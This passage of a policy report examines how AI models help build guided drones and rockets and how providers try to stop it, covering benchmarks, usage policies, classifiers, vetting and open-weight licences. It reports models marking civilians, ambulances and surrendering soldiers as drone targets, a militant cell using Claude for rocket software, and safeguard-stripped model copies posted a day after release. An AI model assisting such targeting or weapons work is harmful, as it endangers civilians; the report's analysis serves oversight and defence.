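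Andon Labs then tried Fable 5's software on a real drone. It followed a person more closely than the baseline software did, but it could not navigate between rooms by itself, and it flew the drone into a wall that it had misidentified as a doorway. Mapping errors caused the failure in flight, and mapping had also been the weakest part in the simulated tests, which is some evidence that the simulations are useful. However, the drone moved slowly, and Andon Labs tested it in only one office.

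Drone-Bench is better evidence than the September study that results are improving with each generation of models. Its 15 models go back to GPT-4o, from 2024. The September scores come from a handful of recent models, and the apparently older Mythos Preview beat Mythos 5 in the strike task. But the people who set Drone-Bench's baseline used coding agents, so a model that passes it can match a team that already has AI. The benchmark doesn't measure how far ahead that model or team is of a team without AI.

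Holder built a separate benchmark with nearly the same name, DroneBench, with four tasks drawn from writing a drone control system. Scores have risen steadily on it too, and recent models succeed more than half the time. In *Robot builds a robot's brain*, Burke (2025) had an AI model write all the code for a drone's command and control station, with minimal human input, and demonstrated it on a real drone in flight. Burke works in a university department of electrical engineering and computer science, and so was well placed to judge the code. A control station is also easier to write than terminal guidance software. Still, Burke used real hardware more than a year before Anthropic published its simulations, and models have improved a great deal since.

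In November 2026, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reported "substantial progress on robotics evaluations" and three working electronic devices that the models had designed from scratch. The devices are a small sign that AI may help with hardware engineering as well as software. The announcement does not update the September scores, and no results for these models on the strike, payload or GPS tasks appear to be public. Given the trend in Drone-Bench, the new models would very likely beat Opus 5 on at least some of those tasks.

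*Frontier models have few guardrails around autonomous weapons* (2026), by the AI evaluation company Vals AI, describes tests that asked recent models to find people and mark targets in drone and satellite images. The models usually did so, and in the drone images they often marked civilians, ambulances and soldiers who were surrendering or incapacitated as targets. Many also marked a school in Minab, Iran, where a US strike had killed more than 150 civilians in February. The tests measured whether models would take part, and Vals AI states that they did not establish how effective the models would be in a working weapon. A model that marks ambulances is poorly suited to an army that wants to obey the law of war, though it may be more useful to a group that doesn't care whom it hits.

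### Motors, parts and test launches

How much AI helps a group build a guided weapon depends on what the group needs besides software. Anthropic's report describes a single user, probably a consultant in Bamako, who used Claude to do most of the engineering for a system to monitor about 25 million SIM cards for Mali's state intelligence service. The state could provide access to the phone networks, so the project mainly lacked good software. A guided rocket also needs a motor that burns evenly, a body that survives the launch, and moving parts that respond accurately to the software's commands. Claude can explain how these parts work and do calculations for them, but it can't manufacture them.

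The strongest argument that AI helps a great deal is that people who could write the software were often the scarcest resource. Anthropic expects AI to give armed groups with few resources expertise they never had, and to help states get more out of the analysts and engineers they already employ. It also says researchers still need to find out whether AI can help either overcome shortages of materials.

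Testing is a bigger obstacle for large missiles than for small drones. A dozen failed launches cost nothing in the simulation. A dozen crashed first-person-view drones would cost about $5,000 at Ukrainian prices, which many armed groups could afford. A dozen failed ballistic missiles would be a disaster for almost any of them, and each launch might reveal the test site. AI is therefore likely to give more practical help with small drones than with large missiles, even if it writes equally good code for both.

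The Yemeni cell's simulator reduced its need for test flights, but a simulator needs some measurements from real flights. The cell also asked Claude about a rocket test that had apparently failed. How much this helped depends on how long its members would have taken to find the cause alone, which nobody outside the cell can measure.

Some groups can avoid most of these difficulties because a state supplies them with weapons or parts, as Iran has done for Hezbollah and the Houthis. A chatbot that writes flight code adds little for such a group while the shipments keep arriving. It becomes more useful if the sponsor cuts back or an enemy closes the smuggling route, but mainly to a group that still has workshops, parts and some people who know how to assemble the weapons.

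## Why can AI companies not reliably block weapons work?

When a group that has workshops and parts asks a hosted model for the missing software, the provider can refuse. Providers refuse much weapons work, and Anthropic blocked many of the Yemeni cell's requests. But a provider sees only questions and code, and whether these contribute to a weapon usually depends on what the user plans to do with them.

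### The controls a provider has

Every large provider has a usage policy that tells customers what they may not do. According to Stanford CRFM's *Acceptable Use Policies for Foundation Models* (2024), developers make these policies binding through terms of service or licences, but enforce them unevenly. A policy won't deter someone building a missile, but it does give the provider grounds to close their account.

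Before a customer sends any requests, a provider can refuse to serve certain countries and ask new customers to prove who they are. The model may also decline a request because its developer trained it to refuse certain kinds of work. Classifiers provide a separate check. One Anthropic safeguards plan combines classifiers that block answers in real time with more powerful ones that examine conversations offline. The offline check can be more thorough, but the user may already have the answer by the time it finishes.

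If an account looks suspicious, investigators can read its history, search for linked accounts and ban them. They can also share what they learn, which is important because a ban only ends a user's access to one company's models. After one extortion case, Anthropic banned the accounts, built a classifier for that kind of activity and gave technical indicators to the authorities.

### What the published rules prohibit

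Providers differ on which weapons work they forbid. The table compares Anthropic's *Usage Policy*, OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), Google's *Generative AI-Prohibited Use Policy* (2024), SpaceXSI's (formerly xAI's) *Acceptable Use Policy* (2026), Moonshot AI's *Kimi Terms of Services* (2026) and DeepSeek's *Terms of Use* (2026). The Moonshot terms apply only to users in mainland China. The date for Anthropic's policy comes from ConductAtlas, a site that tracks changes to companies' terms.

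| Provider and product | Date of the rules | Relevant prohibitions |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic (Claude) | November 12, 2026 | Designing, producing, modifying or testing weapons; software for targeting or fire control; arming drones |
| OpenAI (ChatGPT) | November 20, 2026 | Developing, procuring or using weapons, including conventional ones |
| Google (Gemini) | December 17, 2024 | Illegal activity, violence, violent extremism and terrorism, with no clause that names weapons |
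| SpaceXSI (Grok) | August 14, 2026 | Biological, chemical and mass-destruction weapons; "critically harming" human life; breaking export laws |
| Moonshot AI (Kimi) | November 12, 2026 | "Any military-related purpose" |
| DeepSeek | March 27, 2026 | Promoting violence or terrorism; instructions for crimes; seriously harmful "dangerous purposes" |

Anthropic's rules are the most specific, and they clearly cover the Yemeni cell's rocket software. Under Google's or SpaceXSI's rules, an insurgent group doing the same work would probably break the general clauses on violence, terrorism or harm to human life, but it is less clear that a licensed arms manufacturer would. Under separate Google guidelines, the Gemini app should not produce "guides for building weapons". This comes closer to an explicit ban, but software that steers a weapon is not quite a guide to building one.

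Moonshot's wording is so broad that it seems to rule out an army's payroll software. Anthropic instead prohibits certain uses but doesn't exclude any industry, so a missile manufacturer may use Claude for its accounts. This is fairer to people who work in defence, but Anthropic then has to judge what each piece of work is for.

Some weapons work may also be allowed. Anthropic can tailor its restrictions in contracts with certain government customers if it judges the safeguards adequate. OpenAI requires its own review and approval for national security uses, and grants some partners exceptions case by case. A provider that makes such exceptions needs to know who is asking, because it can't simply train its models to refuse every military request.

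### Inferring purpose from a request

Civilian drones and weapons share so much flight code that a single request may not show what the code is for. A classifier has a reasonable chance of recognising code for a weapon's final approach to its target, because few civilians need a drone to hit a car at full speed. But much of the other work on a guided weapon doesn't have to look military.

Anthropic's rules for civilian machines show how close civilian and weapons work can be. If Claude's output steers a drone near people without human approval, a qualified person must be able to stop the drone, and it must stop or hold a safe state when it loses its connection. A weapon with terminal guidance carries on when the link fails. But these requirements don't apply to code that a qualified person reviews before running it. The exemption is sensible because it covers most ordinary drone programming.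 A rocket engineer who checks Claude's code before a launch works the same way.

DeepSeek makes developers who build products on its models responsible for regulating their own users. Its *Open Platform Terms of Service* (2025) describe a neutral service that "cannot determine the intended purpose and use". This claim is convenient for DeepSeek, which elsewhere reserves the right to review users' behaviour by technical means. It is also partly true, because a provider whose model is built into someone else's product may see only fragments of what the final user is doing.

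A provider could ask users for their purpose, but it would have to trust the answer, and users can conceal both their purpose and their location. Tech Against Terrorism's July test showed that models already respond to stated purposes. Anthropic notes in its discussion of biology that openly malicious users are often unsophisticated. If the same is true of weapons, safeguards that depend on stated intent mostly catch the people least likely to build a working missile.

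Some users may not know they are working on a weapon. Anthropic gives the example of Biopreparat, the Soviet biological weapons programme, which employed thousands of researchers, most of whom thought they were doing basic or defensive research. An engineer at a subcontractor could honestly tell an AI provider that a flight controller was for survey drones when it was for a weapon.

### A base-rate example

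Even a very accurate classifier would raise mostly false alarms, because weapons work is such a small share of engineering work. The following example uses invented numbers.

Suppose engineers hold 10 million sessions with a model, and 100 of them are for weapons work. A classifier that catches 99% of the weapons sessions and wrongly flags 0.1% of the rest would flag 99 weapons sessions and about 10,000 others.

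| | Sessions | Flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Serving weapons | 100 | 99 |
| Everything else | 9,999,900 | about 10,000 |
| Total | 10,000,000 | about 10,100 |

Only 99 of the roughly 10,100 alarms, or about 1%, are correct. Catching the one weapons session the classifier missed would barely change this. For half the alarms to be correct, the classifier would have to raise about a hundredth as many false alarms, or one for every 100,000 innocent sessions.

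The classifier is still useful, because a session it flags has about a one in 100 chance of involving weapons work, compared with one in 100,000 for a session picked at random. Checking every alarm for 15 minutes would take about 2,500 hours, a little more than one person's working year, which a large AI company could easily afford. The example is therefore a better argument against automatic blocking than against classifiers, although a human reviewer who sees only one session may also be unable to tell what it is for.

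Automatic blocking would interrupt about 100 legitimate sessions for every weapons session it stopped. If each interruption took an hour of an engineer's time, the total would be 10,000 hours, or about five working years. Stopping a missile programme would easily justify that loss, but a block may only delay a determined group. The interruptions would also fall unevenly. A student in a rocketry club or a company that makes delivery drones might run into the classifier every day, while most programmers never noticed it. Anthropic rightly acknowledges that a block doesn't in itself mean the user has broken its rules, but the engineer's work is still interrupted.

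A false-alarm rate as low as 0.1% is also hard to measure. Anthropic built a classifier for nuclear weapons queries with the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the US agency that maintains the country's nuclear warheads. In tests it caught 94.8% of these queries and raised no false alarms, according to Axios' *Anthropic, DOE team up to spot dangerous nuclear chats* (2025). Anthropic validated it on hundreds of synthetic prompts. If, say, 300 of those were harmless, a classifier that wrongly flags 1% of harmless prompts would still have about a one in 20 chance of raising no false alarms. In the invented example, that rate would mean 100,000 false alarms.

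Anthropic later reported that early data from real conversations suggested the classifier worked well there too, which is more reassuring than the test. But nuclear weapons are probably an easier subject for a classifier than flight code. The NNSA could supply a list of indicators that separate weapons work from nuclear energy, medicine and policy. Few people need to ask how to build a nuclear device as part of their job, while many write flight code for a living.

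### What whole accounts reveal

A provider can also look at everything an account has done. Suppose the 10 million sessions come from a million accounts with 10 sessions each, and 10 of the accounts belong to weapons makers. If false alarms were random, probably no civilian account would have three or more. Investigators could look into every account with at least three alarms and find the weapons makers and almost nobody else.

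In practice, false alarms are concentrated among certain users. An engineer who writes tracking software for drones may set off the classifier in every session, because the work always looks the same. At worst, all 10,000 false alarms would come from 1,000 such engineers, whose accounts would look exactly like those of the 10 weapons makers. Then only about 1% of the suspicious accounts would belong to weapons makers, however many alarms the investigators waited for.

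Finding a different kind of evidence therefore helps more than counting alarms from the same classifier. Suppose five of the ten weapons makers disguise their location, but only five of the 1,000 engineers do. If investigators start with flagged accounts that disguise their location, half of those accounts will belong to weapons makers, compared with about 1% of all flagged accounts. They will miss the other five weapons makers, so they still need other clues.

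Anthropic found strong evidence of this kind in the case of a Russian procurement manager. The manager sought German-made magnetometers, which measure magnetic fields, supposedly for civilian biomedical work. But the manager also had Claude write briefings that described the purchases to a director as a way to evade European trade controls.

In another case, a user in China spent dozens of sessions gathering public information about directed-energy weapons, which disable their targets with microwaves or other radiation. A journalist might want the same kind of information. But the user then had Claude draft briefings for restricted circulation to senior Communist Party, military or state security leaders, which a journalist would be unlikely to do.

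However, an account doesn't always correspond to one person. One account in Anthropic's biology cases belonged to a reseller serving more than a dozen unrelated customers, who exchanged tens of thousands of messages with Claude within days. One customer's work in such an account is no evidence of what another is doing. The Russian drone freelancers created the opposite problem by spreading their work over several accounts.

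Privacy commitments also limit what investigators can see. Some business customers use services with zero data retention, which means nobody stores their conversations. This protects trade secrets and confidential records, and many legitimate companies would not use a hosted model without it. But it leaves investigators no history to read, so the provider depends much more on its classifiers to catch misuse as it happens.

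### The new weapons classifiers

Anthropic introduced its classifiers for weapons development and high-yield explosives after finding misuse of the kind seen in Yemen. It expects them to be "imperfect" because the same engineering has civilian and military uses, but argues that starting with an imperfect safeguard and improving it is better than leaving the risk unaddressed. That is reasonable if the company tracks how many legitimate engineers it blocks. It announced the classifiers without a catch rate or a false-alarm rate, so outsiders can't tell how well they work.

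Earlier safety work concentrated on other weapons. Anthropic named cyber harm, high-yield explosives, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons as examples of high-risk domains where it tested uplift with governments and private companies. Semafor's *Anthropic hires explosives expert to prevent misuse* (2026) reported that in March 2026 Anthropic was recruiting a policy manager for chemical weapons and explosives, and that OpenAI had a similar job. An expert in those fields will not necessarily recognise guidance code for a rocket.

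Anthropic's experience in biology suggests that classifiers can help even when they don't stop a user entirely. The bird flu researcher in its September report exchanged thousands of messages with Claude over several weeks, but did all of this work on the weakest models because Anthropic's classifiers blocked it on the stronger ones. The same restriction could matter a great deal for weapons, because Sonnet 5 did much worse than Opus 5 in the simulated drone strikes.

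In biology, Anthropic accepts that its safeguards will often interfere with legitimate work. It launched Claude Fable 5 with restrictions on a wide range of dual-use biological research, on the grounds that misuse could be catastrophic. Equally broad restrictions on drone software would be harder to justify, because a guided rocket can kill people but can't start a pandemic, and far more people want help with ordinary flight code than with altering viruses.

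### Disclosures by other companies

Anthropic regards the misuse it found as an industry-wide problem. But the July 2026 Microsoft report it cites is about a Russian espionage group stealing data from hotel guests, not about anyone using a model to write guidance software.

OpenAI and Google describe their enforcement in general terms, without saying how often they find someone working on a weapon. OpenAI says it monitors for violations, with privacy safeguards, and lets users appeal. Google uses both automated systems and human review, according to the help page for its *Generative AI Prohibited Use Policy*.

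Anthropic wrote in September that, to its knowledge, no company had previously published evidence of potential misuse of its own platform for biological weapons. Companies have little commercial reason to publish such cases, and those that do may look less safe than competitors that don't. Claude's prominence in public reports of weapons work is therefore weak evidence that weapons makers prefer it, or that Anthropic's safeguards are worse than other companies'.

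### Identity checks

Companies that host AI models differ in how much information they require from new users. DeepSeek accepts an email address or an account with another company. In mainland China, Moonshot AI requires a mobile phone number or an outside account that is already verified under the user's real name. OpenAI required developers to register their applications until November 2022, when it switched to automated and manual monitoring, according to the change log in its current policy.

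Stricter identity checks would make bans harder to escape. In one of Anthropic's biology cases, the operator who returned within days of a ban was soon developing the platform with consumer subscriptions under new identities. Requiring a verified identity document for each subscription would have made this slower and riskier, but not impossible, because people can borrow, buy or forge documents.

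A provider also can't learn everything it needs to know from an identity document. The user who worked on the anti-torpedo system claimed to be a manufacturer in the US defence sector, but Anthropic concluded that the user was associated with a Chinese one. A passport check might have exposed a false name or nationality, but it would have been much less useful for establishing the user's employer and could not have shown what the software was for.

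Identity checks would considerably reduce users' privacy, because they can link legal names to the questions people ask chatbots about their health, legal troubles and politics. DeepSeek keeps records of suspected illegal behaviour and reports it to the authorities. Moonshot AI retains registration data and activity logs after a user closes an account, as the law requires. Where criticism of the government can be a crime, verified identities would make such records much more dangerous for users. A database of identity documents would also attract thieves, and checking hundreds of millions of people would be expensive when almost none of them are building weapons.

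### Vetted access

A more targeted approach is to let everyone use the model but require proof of identity and purpose for work that classifiers would otherwise block. Users can apply for adjusted safeguards through Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program and Life Sciences Verification Program, but Anthropic names no such programme for aerospace or drone engineering. A drone company flagged by the new weapons classifier may therefore have a harder time getting an exemption than a company that tests computer security.

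The invented example suggests that a programme for vetting drone engineers could work well. If all 10,000 false alarms come from 1,000 engineers, the provider could remove nearly all of the false alarms by vetting those engineers, and nobody else would need to be vetted. It could then use a stricter classifier for everyone outside the programme. In practice, false alarms would be spread across more people, but they would probably still be concentrated enough for vetting to help.

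Established companies would find it easiest to qualify for vetted access. Students, hobbyists and small firms in poorer countries might have no institution to vouch for them, and some of them do useful work. Vetted accounts would also be valuable to thieves. Anthropic reported a cybercrime case in which attackers used a stolen access key to an AI service for roughly three weeks. Providers would still have to monitor approved users, though less intrusively than before.

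Resellers complicate vetting because the provider may never deal with the final user. Since November 20, 2026, OpenAI has required its approval for services that give third parties direct access to its models. This lets OpenAI demand checks from the reseller, though it still has to find the resellers that never apply.

### Displacement to other providers

If one company tightens its checks, weapons makers may move to another. Anthropic says the operator of the biology platform had already built a system that used a competitor's model for requests Claude would refuse. Companies can limit such movement between hosted services by sharing leads, and Anthropic says it alerts other companies when it finds a weapons developer using their platforms too. But unless the law requires the same checks of every provider, a company that adopts them alone will lose some legitimate customers to less strict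 competitors.

Checks on hosted models can still be useful when they push people to other models, because the alternative may be worse at the job. Someone who has to switch from Opus 5 to the open-weight Kimi K3 may need more time, more test flights or a better engineer to make a drone that strikes a vehicle. The simulated payload drops suggest that a group that only wanted to drop grenades would lose much less by switching. Anthropic expects the remaining gap to close eventually, and as it does, strict checks on hosted models will hinder weapons makers less while hindering legitimate engineers as much as before.

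## What control is left once software can be downloaded?

If a provider of hosted AI turns away a weapons maker, the weapons maker can download software instead. A downloaded copy costs almost nothing, runs offline and sends the developer no record of its use. The developer can't recall it. The developer can fix or restrict the next version, but anyone with the old one can keep using it.

The most important software for guided weapons includes open-source autopilots, open vision models and open-weight general models. The strongest general models need data-centre hardware, so outsiders have a little more control over them.

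### ArduPilot's path to the Russian airfields

ArduPilot, a free autopilot for aircraft, boats, submarines and ground vehicles, began as a hobby. According to ArduPilot's history, Chris Anderson started a website for amateur drone builders in May 2007, while making a drone from a Lego robotics kit. Jordi Muñoz, who co-founded a drone company with him, released the first ArduPilot circuit board in 2009. By early 2010 the software could make an aircraft circle a point or return to its launch site.

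On June 1, 2025, Ukraine's security service used ArduPilot in Operation Spider's Web, an attack on airbases deep inside Russia. Trucks carried 117 drones close to the bases, according to Chatham House's *Ukraine’s Operation Spider’s Web is a game-changer for modern drone warfare* (2025). Pilots flew the drones remotely, and ArduPilot kept them on course when a pilot temporarily lost the signal. Ukraine says the drones damaged or destroyed 41 aircraft. Janes, a defence intelligence company, found damaged and destroyed aircraft at four bases (*Operation Spiderweb*, 2025). A planned strike on a fifth failed when the munitions exploded on the way.

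Anderson wrote "That's ArduPilot, launched from my basement 18 years ago" under footage of the attack, according to 404 Media's *Ukraine's Massive Drone Attack Was Powered by Open Source Software*. The article also says the attack "wiped out" a third of Russia's long-range bombers, which overstates Ukraine's count, because that count includes aircraft that were only damaged.

The operation is good evidence that a free autopilot is reliable enough for a serious military attack, but weaker evidence that the autopilot made the attack possible. One of the bases, Belaya, is almost 5,000 kilometres from Kyiv, and the drones got there by road after what Ukraine says was more than a year of preparation. Hamill (2025) wrote in *Battlefield vibe coding and the open source future of drone warfare* that independent actors now find it "frighteningly easy" to produce weapons that once only states had.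 An insurgent group could download the same autopilot in minutes, but it would still need the explosives, the pilots and a way to smuggle drones past the Russian state.

### What the project can forbid

Under ArduPilot's code of conduct (ArduPilot, 2018), members of the development team pledge not to "knowingly support or facilitate" the weaponisation of systems that use the software. If they have reason to think a vehicle may be a weapon, they must also try to understand what the work is for. The pledge applies even when a member is not representing the project. Maintainers can enforce it by rejecting code and banning contributors, but a banned member who builds weapons would still have the software.

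The licence, which applies to everyone else, has no such rule. ArduPilot's *License (GPLv3)* lets people use the code "without any authorization or involvement from our team". A company that sells a product containing ArduPilot must tell its customers that the software is open source and give them access to the source code. An arms manufacturer that sold a missile running ArduPilot would therefore have to give the buyer access to the code, but would not have to tell the developers what the missile was for.

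Adding a ban on military use to ArduPilot's licence would put the software outside the usual definition of open source. That definition does not allow a licence to exclude any "field of endeavor", as Free Software Magazine's *Can the Terms of the GPL Prevent GNU/Linux being used for War?* explains. The developers of a software project called GPU once modified a version of the GPL to restrict harmful uses, and admitted that this broke the rule.

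The best-known argument against such bans comes from Richard Stallman, who founded the free software movement. His essay *Why programs must not limit the freedom to run them* argues that software licences are enforced through courts, and that a state that wants to do something terrible will ignore the licence or have the lawsuit dismissed. He also fears that each developer would ban something different, so nobody could rely on a system assembled from hundreds of components. He disagrees with the aim of the bans too. He is not a pacifist, and he has encouraged armies to adopt free software that they can check for back doors.

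His point about enforcement is convincing for armies, and even more so for insurgents, who are hard to sue, but it is less convincing for companies. A drone manufacturer with civilian customers and money to lose in a lawsuit has reason to obey a licence. A ban would therefore probably deter some law-abiding defence suppliers but would not affect the cell in northern Yemen.

Stallman suggests that developers who dislike a use can leave out the features that serve it. This is difficult for an autopilot. In *To what extent is this ecosystem used in military cases?*, a discussion on ArduPilot's forum, one participant was uneasy that the software supports dropping bags of flour or fruit, because dropping a bomb poses the same technical problem. Another pointed out that the project supports search-and-rescue equipment, which can differ little from weapons. Removing the dropping feature would inconvenience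 rescue teams, and a weapons maker could keep using an older version that has it.

The same participant conceded that ArduPilot is being used as a weapon in many conflicts and that the team could do little except refuse to support or advertise such projects. Refusing support used to be a bigger obstacle, because few people could adapt an autopilot to unfamiliar hardware, but Claude gave the Yemeni cell this kind of help. ArduPilot now has guidelines for AI assistants that contribute code, which forbid generating code that supports weaponisation. A model may well follow the guidelines if it finds them in the project's files, but someone working on a private copy can delete them.

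Companies that sell drone electronics have more control, because each customer has to obtain a physical object. Holybro's *Code of Conduct* rules out sales for military drones or missile guidance, and sales to listed places including Iran and Russia. A buyer can lie about the purpose or use a middleman, but that takes more effort than downloading software.

### Vision models that users finish themselves

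A developer of open vision models has even less chance of spotting their use in a weapon. YOLO, the family of object-recognition models that reportedly runs on Russia's V2U drone, was trained to recognise everyday things such as cars and people. A weapons maker retrains it on battlefield footage to recognise tanks. Nobody could have screened that version before YOLO's release because it didn't exist yet, and it may exist only on the maker's computers.

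Joseph Redmon, who created the original YOLO, announced in 2020 that he had stopped doing computer vision research, partly because of its military applications. His withdrawal made very little difference, because the method was already public and other people went on developing and publishing new versions.

### Military clauses in model licences

Meta's terms for its Llama models banned military use. In November 2024, Reuters reported that Chinese researchers, some of them from the army's Academy of Military Science, had used an early Llama model to build ChatBIT, a tool intended for gathering intelligence and answering military questions. Meta said the use was unauthorised and broke its policy, but it could not take back the downloaded model. Within days, Meta announced that it would let US national security agencies and their contractors use Llama.

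The research paper behind the Reuters report shows that the researchers adapted the model, but not that any Chinese unit relied on it. They started from a small model that was already more than a year old. The episode is still a clear test of the licence, because Meta had banned the use in writing and the researchers had admitted it in print, yet Meta had no practical remedy.

The licences for some of the leading open-weight models of 2026 don't ban military use. Moonshot AI's licence for Kimi K3 lets anyone use, modify and sell the model, and its only restriction on purpose is that users must comply with applicable laws, many of which an army's own government writes. Moonshot does prohibit "any military-related purpose" in the terms for its hosted service in mainland China, where it could detect such use. It couldn't detect military use of downloaded copies.

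The K3 licence is much stricter about money. A company that sells access to the model needs a separate agreement with Moonshot if the company and its affiliates have combined revenue of more than $20 million over 12 months. Interconnected, a technology newsletter, calls that threshold "comically low" because almost every cloud platform that resells models already exceeds it. Moonshot has a reasonable chance of enforcing the clause, since cloud companies advertise what they sell and have assets to lose. The commercial conditions do not apply to internal use, so an army that kept K3 to itself would not have to meet them.

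The French company Mistral released Mistral Large 3 under the Apache 2.0 licence, which does not limit what the model is used for. Microsoft advertised it as available worldwide "without regional restrictions". Mistral has since released a successor.

Amazon chose tighter terms for Ergo, the coding model it released on December 1, 2026. According to *Amazon Ergo* (Cornelißen, 2026), the licence prohibits a range of uses, from fraud to attacks on other people's computer systems, and forbids users to deliberately bypass the model's safeguards. A day after the release, versions with the safeguards bypassed were already on Hugging Face, the site where Amazon had posted the original. Amazon can ask the site to remove these versions, but it cannot ask the people who have already saved a copy to delete it.

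### Hardware as a remaining obstacle

Downloading the best open models is much easier than running them. Kimi K3 is 1.56 terabytes, about as much as a large laptop drive holds (Willison, 2026, *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*). Ergo is smaller, but according to Cornelißen, even its most compact official version needs at least four or eight current data-centre chips, depending on the type. A workshop in a war zone is unlikely to have these chips or a steady enough power supply to run them.

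An armed group without such hardware could rent it, or pay a company that already runs the model. Willison found seven providers offering K3 on the day Moonshot released the weights. Each can close accounts, as Anthropic can, but they compete mainly on price. If one bans a customer, the customer can try the other six.

The R Street Institute, a US think tank that favours free markets, has argued that export controls work only where there is a physical chokepoint. It was writing about a hosted model, for which the argument seems too pessimistic, since a provider can at least close an account. The argument fits downloaded software much better. For the largest models, the remaining chokepoint is the chips needed to run them, and limiting access to chips mostly constrains groups without state backing. A military research institute can run a model on its own network, as the Chinese user who worked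 on air-defence suppression apparently did.

Hardware is a much weaker barrier for small models. A model such as Llama 3.1 8B runs on a good home computer, and small models tend to improve as developers find better training methods. A group that can't run K3 today may be able to run a similarly capable model on a laptop in a few years.

### How far behind are open models?

Nobody can supervise open models, which would matter less if they were many years behind closed ones, but the estimates for 2026 all put the gap at months. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* collects the research group's own figures, while Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026) and Digital Watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation* cover estimates by the British and US governments' AI testing institutes.

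| Estimate | Ability tested | How far open models trail |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General capability since January | 4 months on average |
| US institute, reported by Digital Watch | General capability, DeepSeek V4 only | about 8 months |
| British institute, reported by Semafor, August 2026 | Cyber | 4 to 7 months |
| Epoch AI, September 2026 | Visual and spatial reasoning | about 7 months |
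| Epoch AI, October 2026 | Cyber | 6 to 7 months |

The figures for general capability differ partly because Epoch AI tracked the best open models at each point in time, while the US institute assessed a single Chinese model with its own tests. Whether the gap is shrinking is also unclear. The British estimate for cyber skills was six to ten months at the start of 2025, according to The Decoder, so it has since fallen. But an earlier Epoch AI estimate of the general lag was three months, slightly less than its figure for 2026.

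The lag between closed and open models is hard to measure. A common method compares the date a closed model first reached a certain score with the date an open model matched it. By this method, DeepSeek's R1 was 4.3 months behind OpenAI's o1-preview, according to *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis on an online forum. The method may exaggerate the lag, because the first model to pass a threshold has often been a little lucky, and testers usually run more closed models than open ones, which gives closed models more chances at a lucky score. It also measures only past lags, so it can't show how long open models will take to match the best closed models of December 2026.

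How open models compare with closed ones varies widely by task, which the average doesn't show. In scores that Amazon (2026) published alongside Ergo, Moonshot's newer open model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 77.9 on DeepSWE, a public coding test, ahead of Anthropic's closed Opus 5.5 at 71.3. On Amazon's own test of very long tasks, the best open model, Ergo, scored 20.5, while Anthropic's Fable 5.2 scored 72.6. Developing guidance software probably falls between these two tests, since the code is ordinary but someone has to keep testing and improving it over many attempts. K3's low hit rates in the simulated drone strikes are consistent with this.

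A lag of four to eight months helps defenders who have to patch software before attackers find its flaws. It gives much less protection against weapons makers, because a missile programme that takes years can wait for the next free model. Its developers need only a model good enough for their task, and once an open model reaches that level, they have it permanently. Anthropic's warning that the gap "should not be mistaken for safety" is hard to dispute.

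### Can safeguards survive modification?

Developers train open-weight models to refuse dangerous requests, but anyone who has the weights can undo this with further training. The effects can be as drastic as those in Tech Against Terrorism's October test. Researchers have therefore looked for safeguards that would survive further training.

One approach trains the model so that later attempts to remove its safeguards either fail or ruin the model. In the 2025 conference paper *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, Qi, Wei and colleagues re-examined prominent defences of this kind and found that small changes to the test could make them fail. They warned that such evaluations easily mislead people into thinking a safeguard is more durable than it is.

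Leaving dangerous knowledge out of the training data has worked better. For *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien, Casper and colleagues trained models of 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on data filtered to remove material related to biological threats. The filtering withstood 10,000 steps of further training on that material, more than ten times as much as earlier defences had, and did not measurably reduce the models' ability in other subjects. But the models could still use the missing information when someone included it in the prompt. They were also tiny by 2026 standards, so the method may not work as well on a model such as K3.

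Filtering training data would be a poor way to stop a model from writing guidance software. The mathematics of steering a vehicle to a point is in ordinary engineering textbooks, whereas much of the dangerous biology is in a specialised literature that most users never need. A model that had never seen that mathematics would be useless to a company that makes delivery drones. Developers could still filter out material specifically about warheads or missiles, but a capable model could probably work out much of the guidance problem from civilian knowledge. Anthropic has called for urgent research into more robust safeguards for open-weight models, but even a breakthrough would protect only future models, because people already have copies of K3 and Ergo.

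### What open release is good for

Most people who download an autopilot want to survey a field, film something or learn how drones work. ArduPilot's licence also protects drone buyers by letting them replace the software and keep flying if the manufacturer stops supporting their drone, which ArduPilot says has already happened. Researchers need access to the inner workings of software to study it, and many of them could not afford to build their own.

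Open models also help defenders. The Decoder reports that Hugging Face used them to help fend off a cyberattack. A company or government with confidential data can run an open model on its own hardware without sending the data to a provider. Amazon says its customers asked for this control.

Small states have another reason to want open models, because access to a hosted model can end without warning. According to the R Street Institute, the US government ordered Anthropic on June 12, 2026, to bar foreign nationals from two of its models, and by midnight the company had disabled both worldwide. Ukraine, which could not have developed everything it needed from scratch, has based a considerable part of its drone industry on free software and open vision models.

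Raffi Krikorian, Mozilla's chief technology officer, argued in Axios' *China's open-weight Kimi model stuns AI world with frontier-level results* (2026) that US AI companies would have little reason to lobby against open-weight models unless they feared the competition. That fear is probably part of their motive, but their warnings could still be correct. Mozilla also has a stake in the debate, since it has long promoted open software.

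The case for keeping autopilots and small vision models open is very strong. They have enormous civilian uses, existing copies are good enough for weapons, and restricting new versions would mostly hurt people who obey the rules. The arguments are more evenly balanced for the most capable general models, because each new one could add abilities that nobody can yet download.

### Delaying, staging and screening releases

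A developer can offer a new model as a hosted service before releasing its weights, and use the time to see how people misuse it. Moonshot did this for eleven days with K3, which it launched as a hosted service on July 16, 2026, and released for download on July 27. In that interval, the British and US institutes, UK AISI and CAISI, tested the model jointly. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found that K3 performed significantly below the newest closed models. The interval was long enough for a preliminary look at one kind of risk, but it would not have been long enough to find out whether a group could use K3 to build a better drone.

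A six-month delay would have kept K3's weights private until January 2027. That would have given armies and police more time to prepare, and investigators a period in which every user of the model had an account. But Amazon released Ergo in the meantime, so a weapons maker could have downloaded another strong coding model by December. One developer's delay achieves little unless its model is well ahead of every other open model, and the leading developers are in China, the United States and France.

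Staged release means giving access to more people, or to larger versions of a model, step by step. OpenAI did this in 2019 with GPT-2, publishing increasingly large versions over nine months. Staging is most useful if the developer is willing to stop when it finds a problem. The early stages can include independent researchers, who may notice risks that the developer missed.

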